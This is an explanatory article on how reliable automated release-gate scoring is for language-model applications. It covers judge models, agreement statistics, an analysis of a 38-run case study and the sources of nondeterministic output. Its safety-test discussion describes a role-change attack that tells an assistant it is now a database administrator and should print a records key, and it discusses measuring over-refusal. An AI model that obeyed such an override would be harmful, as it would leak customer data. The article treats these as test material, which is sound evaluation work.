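# Reliability of automated scoring in continuous self-testing of language-model applications

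## How a self-testing pipeline scores a build and decides on its release

Automated self-testing is a way of deciding whether a new version of a language-model application is fit to release. The application includes the model, its prompts, the tools it can call, the documents it can search and the code that connects them. Whenever developers change any of these, a script runs a stored set of test questions through the new version, other programs score the answers, and a fixed rule converts the scores into a release decision. Ordinary software tests assume that the same input gives the same output, but a language model can answer the same question in different words each time, and sometimes with a different conclusion. The scorer, which is often a language model too, therefore has to handle answers that nobody wrote down in advance.

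### One test case, from code change to decision

Suppose an online electronics shop has a support assistant that can look up orders, search its policy pages and issue refunds. A developer rewrites the assistant's instructions to make its answers shorter. Merging that change produces a build, a version of the application that is a candidate for release. The pipeline starts the build in a staging environment, a private copy of the live system, and tests it on the suite, the team's set of 200 test cases. One full pass through the suite is called a run.

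In one test case, a customer writes, "The headphones I bought three weeks ago hurt my ears. Can I send them back?" The test account has a matching order from 21 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 14 days. The assistant looks up the order, retrieves the returns page and replies, "Sorry, the 14-day window has closed", with a link to the page. The pipeline saves the reply and an execution log containing every tool call, the retrieved text and the timings.

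Then the scorers run. A few lines of code search the reply for a link to a policy page, and a few more check the test database to confirm that the assistant issued no refund. A judge, a language model that scores another model's answer against written instructions, receives the question, the reply and the instruction to pass any reply that declines the return and gives the reason. The judge outputs "pass". The database check matters because a reply can be wrong about what the application did. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent writes that a flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists.

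After the last case, the pipeline averages the verdicts. Suppose 184 of 200 cases pass on task success (92%), 49 of 50 safety cases pass (98%), and 54 of the 60 answers that need a source include one (90%). The gate, the rule that turns a run's scores into a decision, compares these scores with thresholds of 90%, 95% and 85% and releases the build. With five more failures on task success, the score would have been 179 of 200, or 89.5%, and the gate would have held the build back. If those five failures were scoring errors, the result would be a false block, in which the gate stops a build that was good enough. Scoring errors that count failures as passes can cause a false release, in which the gate releases a build that should have been held back.

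*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate that scored 38 runs of a marketing assistant. The gate promotes a build when all five of its measures meet their thresholds, rejects it when any measure misses a critical line (for the pass rates, 70% of the target), and otherwise holds it for engineers to examine. Some failures should not be averaged with others. For severe harms, such as illegal content, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends "hard gates" that allow no failures on the suite. Where no absolute standard exists, it suggests comparing the build with the previous version.

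Teams also differ in how often they run the full suite. Maiorano's pipeline ran on every merge to the main branch. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a cheaper schedule, with conventional unit tests on every code change, batches of model evaluations on development and staging deployments, and scenario tests before release. Anthropic adds model upgrades as a trigger, since a new model can alter every answer even if the team's code stays the same.

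### Scoring free text

The simplest scorer checks whether the answer exactly matches a stored one. IMDA notes that this suits multiple-choice questions and little else. If the stored answer to the headphones case is "You can no longer return these headphones", the assistant's correct reply fails because it is worded differently.

Counting shared words is no better here, because it scores the wrong reply above the correct one. The correct reply, "Sorry, the 14-day window has closed", shares no words with the stored answer and scores zero. The wrong reply, "You can still return these headphones", shares five words with the stored answer, which is 5/6 of the reply and 5/7 of the stored answer. Its F1 score, which combines those two fractions into one number between 0 and 1, is 10/13, or about 0.77.

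Automated graders can also penalise correct numerical answers for rounding. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". After researchers fixed the grading and some faulty tasks, and gave the model a less restrictive framework, it scored 95% without being retrained. The grading fixes account for only part of that gain.

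Rule-based checks, which are scorers written in ordinary code, remain the best choice for anything code can verify. For a refund task, Anthropic lists checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and left the ticket marked as resolved. Such checks are fast and cheap to run, and they return the same result every time. But they break easily. A rule that requires tool calls in a fixed order will fail an agent that found another valid route, so Anthropic prefers to grade the outcome rather than the path the agent took.

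Trained classifiers are models built to recognise particular properties, such as toxic language. IMDA mentions OpenAI's Moderation API as an example. Such classifiers are easy to plug in and fairly consistent, but their categories are fixed. A hate speech classifier cannot determine whether the assistant may discuss a competitor's prices.

Judges fill the gap because a team can write any instruction it likes. The verdict comes in one of several forms:

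- **Pass or fail.** The pipeline can average these directly.
- **A numeric score**, for instance from 1 to 10. This preserves degrees of quality, but someone has to decide which score counts as good enough, and a 7 from one judge may be a 9 from another.
- **A choice between two answers**, typically the old build's and the new one's. This can show that the new build is better. It cannot show that either is fit to release.

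This flexibility has drawbacks. IMDA warns that judges can give inconsistent verdicts across runs and can favour longer answers. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality, writing a clear rubric, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when information is missing. The gate then needs a rule for "Unknown" answers, because counting them as failures gives a different pass rate from leaving them out of the average.

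### What the three rates measure

The list of checks determines what "task success" means. Maiorano computes it as the number of tests with no recorded issue divided by the total number of tests. Under such a rule, a correct answer can fail because the application took the wrong internal route to it. A single verdict per test is crude for long answers, and IMDA suggests splitting them into separate claims. Precision is then the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the shop's assistant explains the 14-day limit but omits that the customer pays for shipping, its precision is 100% and its completeness is 50%, because it gave one of the two expected claims.

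Safety is the share of safety tests in which the application behaves acceptably. The tests include attempts to override its instructions, extract personal data or draw out harmful advice. An application that refuses everything would score high on these tests, so IMDA recommends also measuring over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For the electronics shop, one such request could be "How do I kill a frozen laptop process?"

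Evidence needs the most care because two different measurements have similar names. Maiorano's "evidence coverage" is the share of tests requiring retrieval that show an explicit sign of a citation, either in the text or as a source identifier. It measures whether a citation is present, not whether the source supports the claim. Maiorano calls the latter "citation fidelity" and proposes it as an additional measure for legal applications. If the shop's assistant wrote "You have 30 days to return them" and linked to the page that says 14, the answer would still count toward evidence coverage.

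The usual measure of whether the retrieved text supports an answer is a grounding score, the share of the answer's claims that the text backs up. DeepEval, an open-source implementation that IMDA describes, uses the same language model to extract the claims and to check each one against the retrieved text. The score therefore depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong at either step. An answer with a perfect grounding score can still be false. If the returns page is out of date, an answer can follow it faithfully and mislead the customer.

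### Why a pass rate moves when quality has not

Suppose the shop's assistant scores 92% on Monday and 88% on Thursday, and nobody has touched it. There are three places to look.

The test cases may have changed. Teams add hard cases as they discover them, which lowers the pass rate. Even a suite that never changes is only a sample of what customers might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about the wider population is larger because it includes the luck of which questions the team picked. When two builds are tested on the same suite, that luck affects the comparison between them much less than it affects how far the result generalises.

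A score may have changed because the application's answers did. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the assistant may decline the headphones return on Monday and accept it on Thursday. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation "prediction variance" and the spread between questions "data variance". Two suites with the same average score can have very different amounts of each. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but on the table problems their results were steadier on any one question and varied more between questions. Repeating the run helps with unsteady answers, but only more test cases help with an unrepresentative suite.

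The scorer may have changed its verdicts on answers of the same quality. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared this with the variation in the answers themselves. Collecting fresh answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 Thinking produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges. This is mildly reassuring about judges, but the benchmark had only three sets of answers per model. It also used a fixed group of judges, which should smooth out some of the noise a single judge would show.

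### Repeatability, agreement between judges, and accuracy

Re-running a judge tests its repeatability, which is how often it gives the same verdict on the same answer. Agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict, and accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match careful human labels. Judges can be repeatable and agree with each other but still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that wrongly assumes a 30-day return window will fail the correct answer to the headphones case every time, and a second judge with the same error will agree with it.

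A judge can score consistently and still disagree with other judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the same answers ten times with one judge and also with three different judges. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between repeats and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the quality measured. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, a gap that re-running either judge would not have closed.

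A bigger suite would not correct a judge's habitual leniency either, because random noise shrinks as test cases accumulate but leniency stays the same size. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and then judge all the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave GPT-5.2's answers an average of 7.91, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 9.71. The averages from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 itself fell in between. Averaging over several judges evens out their differences. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves any bias that all the judges share, so the panel's average is not the true score either.

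How much a judge's constant leniency matters depends on the gate. If the shop's judge gives every build a pass rate four percentage points too high, a comparison between the old build and the new one still comes out about right, but a build with a true pass rate of 86% clears a fixed threshold of 90%. If the team replaces the judge between builds, the comparison is wrong too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to keep the same graders and rubrics when comparing versions. It also tells them to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, the only one of these precautions that addresses accuracy.

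### Cohen's kappa

When most answers pass, validating a judge by the percentage of answers on which it agrees with humans overstates its reliability. If humans pass 95% of answers, a judge that passes everything without reading it agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. For pass/fail verdicts,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

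where $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which the raters agree, $a$ and $b$ are the shares that each rater passes, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two handed out their passes independently. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that passes everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.95$ and a kappa of exactly 0.

Two people can run into the same effect. Maiorano had two evaluators label 60 of the marketing assistant's test cases, and they agreed on 83.3% of them with a kappa of only 0.359. The published agreement figures imply these counts:

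| | Evaluator 2 passes | Evaluator 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 passes | 46 | 2 |
| Evaluator 1 fails | 8 | 4 |

One evaluator gave a pass to 80% of the cases and the other to 90%, so the agreement expected by chance was $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Their actual agreement of 83.3% was 0.093 above chance, out of a possible 0.26, which gives a kappa of 0.359. The table shows that they disagreed on most of the failures. At least one evaluator failed 14 of the cases, but both failed only 4 of them. If each had passed half the cases, the same 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.67.

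Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad answers, even when the judge is no better or worse. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% (the share of truly good answers it passes) and a specificity of 80% (the share of truly bad answers it fails). On a sample that is half good and half bad, it agrees with the true labels 87.5% of the time and its kappa is 0.75. On a sample that is 95% good, agreement rises to 94% but kappa falls to 0.55. Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, but measuring specificity requires enough bad answers. A suite of 200 cases with 95% good answers has only ten bad ones, so each shifts the estimate of specificity by ten percentage points.

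## A release gate in use: 38 runs of one marketing assistant

Maiorano's study, published in March 2026, records one release gate's decisions over four weeks of ordinary development. The application was a marketing assistant that a company used internally and had not yet released to customers. Maiorano designed and analysed the study alone, but published the scores of every run, so anyone can redo the calculations.

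### The assistant and its suite

The assistant has eight agents, each handling one part of the work. One screens incoming messages for attacks, one adds context, one works out what the user wants and one writes the response. The other four handle common questions, research, actions and small talk. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and depended on outside services for some of its data.

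The suite grew from 59 cases to 86, 88, 106 and finally 133. Some cases were everyday questions from internal use, and others needed several tools or several turns of conversation. The suite also included attacks and traps, such as questions about features that did not exist. One attack told the assistant that it was now a database administrator and should print the key to the customer records system. The team added cases when internal use or a failed run exposed a weakness, and its developers wrote new attacks as the assistant gained abilities.

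The 38 runs covered about 20 releases, and a few runs used reduced suites of 13, 50 or 83 cases. The median run took just under seven minutes, and each extra case added about six seconds.

### Five measures, scored mostly by rules

The table lists the five thresholds for promoting a build and the 70% thresholds below which the gate rejects one, a decision Maiorano calls a rollback. The gate puts builds that fall in between on hold.

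| Measure | What the script counts | Threshold | 70% line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests with no recorded issue | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research context | Multi-turn research tests that keep the context | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Latency | 95th-percentile response time | under 15 s | – | 8.0–14.6 s |
| Safety | Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Retrieval tests with a sign of a citation | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

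Almost all of this scoring came from rules that checked execution logs for which agents handled the question, how long they took, and whether the response contained a citation. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was used only in a separate check of 60 cases. The 38 decisions are therefore evidence about rule-based checks and provide little evidence of how a judge would have performed.

The list originally had six measures. "Success" and "helpfulness" ranked the 38 runs identically because the same issue-detection code produced both, so Maiorano merged them into task success.

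Latency still counts twice, because a slow answer can lower task success as well as the latency measure. In the 60-case check, 16 of the 20 failed cases failed because the answer took longer than 15 seconds. Maiorano found that slower runs tended to have lower task success (a rank correlation of −0.47) and suggested that timeouts and retries harm both. Part of that correlation may come from this double counting.

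Maiorano set the thresholds from earlier trial runs. Task success had been about 92–95% in those trials, so the 80% threshold left room for harder tests without blocking builds. With such a wide margin, a large regression can pass the gate. On the 106-case suite, 22 cases would have had to fail before the score dropped below 80%, and the worst run had nine failures. Latency came much closer to its limit. Run 36 took 14.6 seconds, and a slowdown of less than half a second would have put that build on hold.

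### Thirty-six promotions and two rollbacks

The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rolled back the first two. Both had perfect task success, acceptable latency and a 97% safety score, but their evidence coverage was 50%, below the 56% threshold. Coverage rose to 100% in the third run and stayed there except in three later runs, where it was 86% or 90%.

The jump from 50% to 100% on a suite of the same size looks like the repair of a single fault, perhaps in the code that attaches sources. It shows why a gate needs more than one measure. It was also a fairly easy test for the script, which only had to detect missing citations.

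Maiorano then ran an ablation, recalculating the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. Removing the safety measure changed none of the decisions, but without evidence coverage the gate would have promoted all 38 runs. A gate using only task success and latency would also have promoted them all, as would conventional software tests alone.

The only severe failures in the ablation are the two runs that the full gate had already rolled back for poor evidence coverage, so a gate without that measure was bound to miss them. This weakens Maiorano's conclusion that evidence coverage was the main detector of severe regressions. The ablation does show that the other four measures never determined a decision in these four weeks, though they may be useful against faults that did not occur.

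The claim that promoted builds had no severe regressions is circular in the same way, because the evidence for it is the gate's own results in staging. Estimating how often a gate releases bad builds requires running it on builds already known to be bad.

In a companion paper, *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) did this with a different application, which sorts customer-support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt cut the policy pass rate by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and by 93 on another, and the gate consistently rejected that version. This is reassuring about gross failures, but each test used 60 tickets, which makes a fault that breaks nearly every answer easy to find.

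Smaller faults are harder to detect. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression in another production agent that broke the rule that an order goes through once the customer has explicitly confirmed it. The judge's average score barely changed, and the team found the fault only through exhaustive human review. The same judge had reportedly flagged nothing in a batch of 100 rounds that contained 23 real defects. A single rule-based check that a confirmation leads to an order, run at every code change, would block this kind of regression.

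Maiorano's gate was made of checks like that one, which is a point in its favour. But each check covers only the fault its author thought of, and a gate that lacked the right check could also have produced 36 promotions. This one case can show that such a gate is practical to run on every merge and can stop a build with an obvious defect. It can't show how often the gate wrongly releases or blocks a build, because nobody independently established which of the 38 builds were fit to release.

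### How few cases may lie behind the evidence and safety rates

Evidence coverage was probably calculated from very few cases. The final suite combined a core set of 50 cases with an expanded set of 83. Evidence coverage was 90% in run 34, on the full suite, and 86% in runs 35 and 36, on the expanded set alone. It returned to 100% in runs 37 and 38. The simplest explanation is that one case failed, which would give nine out of ten on the full suite and six out of seven on the expanded set.

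This is an inference from rounded percentages. Two failures, giving 18 out of 20 and 12 out of 14, would fit equally well. The 50% in the first two runs could be one case out of two, two out of four, or even ten out of twenty. The actual counts can be checked in the execution logs in the study's public replication repository. If the smallest numbers are right, the only two rollbacks in the study resulted from one or two missing citations.

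The measure also changes sharply when there are few cases. With seven cases, a build with one missing citation scores 86% and passes, but a build with two scores 71% and goes on hold.

The safety rate, by contrast, hardly moved. All nine runs of the 59-case suite scored 97%, and all eight runs of the 106-case suite scored 96%, even though the builds changed and task success rose and fell. The most likely reason is that the same few cases failed every time.

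A score of 97% could mean one failure among about 33 safety cases, or two failures among all 59 cases if the script calculated the rate over the whole suite. Maiorano published a recalculation restricted to adversarial cases as a separate file, which suggests, but does not prove, that the gate's own rate was not restricted to them. On either reading, one more failure would have lowered the score below 95% and put the build on hold.

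Maiorano's pseudocode also makes it unclear what the safety rate measured. It counts a safety test as safe if the word "blocked" does not appear in the record of agents that handled the message. In the database-administrator attack, however, the guardrail is supposed to flag the message and block access to outside services. Read literally, the pseudocode could score a successful defence as a failure.

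The production code may well differ from the pseudocode, which also treats higher latency as better. That rule would have rolled back every build with a response time under 10.5 seconds, and the recorded decisions clearly did not follow it. Anyone copying the design should still check both lines.

Missing data can also inflate a build's scores. The pseudocode returns 100% for safety or evidence when the suite contains no cases of that kind. Runs 4 and 6 used only 13 cases and scored 100% on both measures, but they may have had no such cases to score. In the companion paper, an automated measure of answer relevance returned no values in any run, and the overall score was an average of the remaining measures. Maiorano reports the omission. A gate that left out missing measures without reporting it could keep promoting builds after one of its scorers had stopped working.

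### Real change or noise

Task success covers the whole suite, so it gives a better idea of how much scores varied. In the eight runs that used 106 cases, it ranged from 91.5% (nine failures) to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points.

Some of that spread is chance. If each case had a 96.5% probability of passing, the average over these runs, and the cases were independent of each other, the standard deviation between runs would be

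$$\sqrt{\frac{0.965 \times 0.035}{106}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Real cases differ in difficulty, and on a fixed suite that makes the expected spread smaller still, because a case that always passes adds no variation. Independent chance would produce a spread as wide as the observed one in only about one set of eight runs in 70.

So something else probably caused the scores to vary. The obvious candidate is the changes developers merged between runs. But failures could also have come in clusters, for example if a slow outside service pushed several answers past 15 seconds in the same run, without any change to the assistant. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody deliberately ran the same build several times. Five runs of the 106-case suite would have taken about 44 minutes at the median speed.

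Each time the suite grew, task success dropped and then recovered. Between the first and last runs at each size, failures fell from five to one with 86 cases, from four to none with 88, from seven to one with 106, and from six to two with 133.

Task success showed a statistically significant decline over the whole study, which Maiorano attributes to harder tests. The drops after each expansion support that explanation. Maiorano also argues that the decline is inconsistent with overfitting, in which developers tune an application to its tests without improving it more generally. The recoveries weaken this argument, because developers who fix each failure on newly added cases and re-run the same cases will see their score rise whether or not the fixes help with other questions.

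The scores could also recover without any fixes. Teams tend to add a case because the assistant has just failed it. If the failure was partly bad luck, the assistant will often pass the same case next time. Keeping some cases hidden from the developers would help detect overfitting, and re-running an old build on the enlarged suite would show how much of the recovery was luck.

### Sixty answers, one judge and two people

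To see whether the automated verdicts matched human opinion, Maiorano drew 60 test cases, 20 that had failed the gate's checks and 40 that had passed. Two people and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted or rejected each response without seeing the automated verdict. The judge's instructions were to accept a response only if it addressed the question, invented nothing and stayed within safe limits. The judge belonged to the same model family as the assistant, which Maiorano acknowledges could bias it in the assistant's favour.

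| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 and Evaluator 2 | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| Judge and Evaluator 1 | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Judge and Evaluator 2 | 73.3% | 0.149 |
| Gate's checks and Evaluator 1 | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Gate's checks and Evaluator 2 | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| Gate's checks and judge | 63.3% | 0.132 |

The figures for the judge and the gate's checks imply that the judge accepted 13 of the 20 responses that the checks had failed, and rejected 9 of the 40 that they had passed. They therefore agreed on 31 passes and 7 failures, or 38 of the 60 cases. The judge passed 44 cases in total and the checks passed 40, so the agreement expected by chance was

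$$p_e = \frac{44}{60}\times\frac{40}{60} + \frac{16}{60}\times\frac{20}{60} = 0.578$$

and kappa was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.633 - 0.578}{1 - 0.578} = 0.13$$

Maiorano's interpretation is that the checks and the judge catch different faults, so low agreement is what one should expect. For slow answers this is clearly right. A judge that reads only the text has no way of knowing that a response took 16 seconds. (Maiorano also writes that the judge accepted all 16 of the slow responses. The published agreement rate allows for 13 at most.)

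But slow answers explain only part of the disagreement. Even if we exclude all 16 and assume that the judge rejected each of the four remaining failures, kappa over the other 44 cases would be only about 0.39, because the judge also rejected nine passed responses.

Those nine are the more worrying group. The faults the judge flagged included responses cut short, made-up feature names, generic replies to specific questions and answers in the wrong language, all of which any user would notice. Maiorano rightly presents them as support for combining several kinds of check. But the judge had no part in the 38 release decisions, so if the faults were real, the gate let them through.

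It is hard to say how many of the judge's nine rejections were real failures. The published kappas imply that Evaluator 1 rejected six of the 40 responses that had passed the checks and Evaluator 2 rejected four, so Evaluator 1 must have accepted at least three of the responses the judge rejected, and Evaluator 2 at least five. The judge was stricter than both evaluators, but their agreement with each other was low (a kappa of 0.36), which makes them an unreliable standard for assessing it.

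Evaluator 2's verdicts were unrelated to the results of the gate's checks. This evaluator rejected 10% of the responses that had passed the checks and 10% of those that had failed, which is why the kappa was zero. Responses that failed for being slow must account for much of this, since the evaluators were rating the quality of the response.

The sample also overrepresents failures. A third of its cases had failed the gate's checks, compared with about 2.5% in the whole study (76 of 3,096, counts calculated from the published percentages). Reweighting the sample to match the study's failure rate gives an overall pass rate of roughly 90% by Evaluator 2's standards, 85% by Evaluator 1's and 77% by the judge's, compared with 97.5% by the gate's checks.

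These estimates are rough. Maiorano stratified the sample by type of question, and with only 40 passed responses, the judge's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. But the threshold for task success was 80%, so the gate might have held many of the builds it promoted if it had used the judge's verdicts.

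## What happens when an unchanged application is tested again

Maiorano's data could not separate the effects of chance from those of the developers' changes, but other researchers have repeated identical tests, sometimes thousands of times. They found that unchanged applications give different answers, even with the setting that is supposed to make a language model predictable.

### How a model picks each token

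A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which developers can usually set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model scores the vocabulary again using the longer text as input.

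Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent whose next token selects one of four actions. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking the customer a question and −1.0 for refusing the request.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
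| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. At temperature 1, the agent starts with something other than the order lookup in 36% of attempts. This first step affects the rest of the attempt, because an agent that escalates immediately has no order details to read.

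Small chances of drawing a different token also add up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a 99% probability at each of 300 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Most different draws change only the wording, but a few change the conclusion.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats it as a special case and always picks the token with the highest probability. Because this involves no random draw, the same question should in principle produce the same answer every time.

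### Why temperature zero still varies

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of digits, so a sum can lose its last digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. If we then add a second 23.4, the result depends on the order of the additions:

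$$(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 \;\to\; 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4 \;\to\; 1270$$

$$1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) \;\to\; 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8 \;\to\; 1280$$

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many servers use to run language models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

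A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition can slightly change the result. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. A graphics chip may split a long sum into pieces to keep all its processors busy, and how it splits the sum can depend on the batch size. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours, even when neither the application nor the model has changed.

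Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation and argues that the order depends on the batch size. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. But when they computed a single row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048, the results differed. The distinction matters because software can keep the order the same across batch sizes. When the researchers did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

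Most of these rounding differences have no effect on the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times through four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters while changing the other questions in the batch. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

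The pattern follows from the softmax formula. When two tokens compete, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.25\,\delta$ at a probability of 50%, but only $0.01\,\delta$ at 99%. A small change can therefore flip a near-tie but not displace a nearly certain token. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

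Fu and colleagues measured more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured more with smaller ones. Their set-ups differed, since Yuan's group compared hardware configurations and Fu's swapped the neighbouring questions on a single chip. On this evidence, no batch size appears to reliably avoid the variation.

Once one token differs between runs, the model generates the rest of each answer from different text. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to his date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

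That flip was harmless, but others decide whether a task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two attempts by a coding agent to add a method to Django, a web framework. The agent used Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, and its reasoning was the same in both attempts for 93 tokens. Then the first attempt continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first searched one file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

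### Retrieval, tools, timing and expert routing

Much of the remaining variation comes from outside the model's arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish several layers where variation can enter, including the text the application assembles for the model, the code that interprets the model's output, and the outside systems that respond to its actions.

- **Retrieval.** If the search index has changed, the assistant reads different passages. The customer's question is the same, but the model's input isn't.
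- **Tools.** Databases, web pages and other live services return new data. A suite can even go out of date by itself. If a test order has a fixed date and was ten days old when the team wrote the case, the electronics shop's 14-day window closes five days later and the correct answer changes.
- **Timing.** A slow service can trigger a timeout, a retry or a fallback answer. It can also fail a case directly, as the 15-second limit did for Maiorano's assistant.
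- **Expert routing.** Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. If an expert can accept only so many tokens at once, other customers' requests may affect where a token goes. Rounding can also flip the router's choice between two experts with nearly equal scores.

Routing in a mixture-of-experts model isn't always a separate obstacle to repeatable answers. Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical answers from one such model, Qwen3-235B, once the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch.

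### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to reuse the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator used in sampling. With the same seed and the same probabilities, sampling picks the same tokens even at a high temperature. But a fixed seed does not prevent rounding differences, which change the probabilities. Some standard sampling functions also give different draws when the batch changes, so the serving software has to keep each request's draws the same across batches.

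Higher numerical precision makes near-ties between candidate tokens less likely to flip. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, when run in bfloat16, but to only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

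The effect on that model's accuracy depended on the benchmark. On MATH500, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups fell from 1.04 to 0.12 percentage points. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, it fell from 9.15 points to zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. A team that always tests on the same hardware should see less variation than this comparison found across machines.

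Full 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it, so the arithmetic is still in 32 bits. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 problems diverged.

Batch-invariant computation keeps the order of addition constant by splitting each sum the same way, however many requests are in the batch. Rounding errors still occur, but they are the same every time. The method is somewhat slower, because the fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning.

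SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34% with two of its three attention components, the parts that relate each token to earlier text. The slowdown with the third was 45% to 55%. In the hardest test, which mixed prompts cut from one long text, 50 trials with a 2,048-token opening gave 10 to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode also works above temperature zero because it accepts a seed for each request. In September 2025 it did not yet support mixtures of experts, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

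A team can address variation from outside the model by recording external conditions and replaying them in each run. It can freeze the search index, restore the test database before every run, set the clock to a fixed date and substitute saved responses for live tools. This narrows the test. For example, a suite that uses saved search results can no longer detect that retrieval has broken.

### What a team can control through an API

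Many teams rent their model through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider chooses the hardware, the number format and the batches. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that setting a seed usually cannot remove the variation these choices cause in managed services. The batch-invariant software helps only if the provider runs it.

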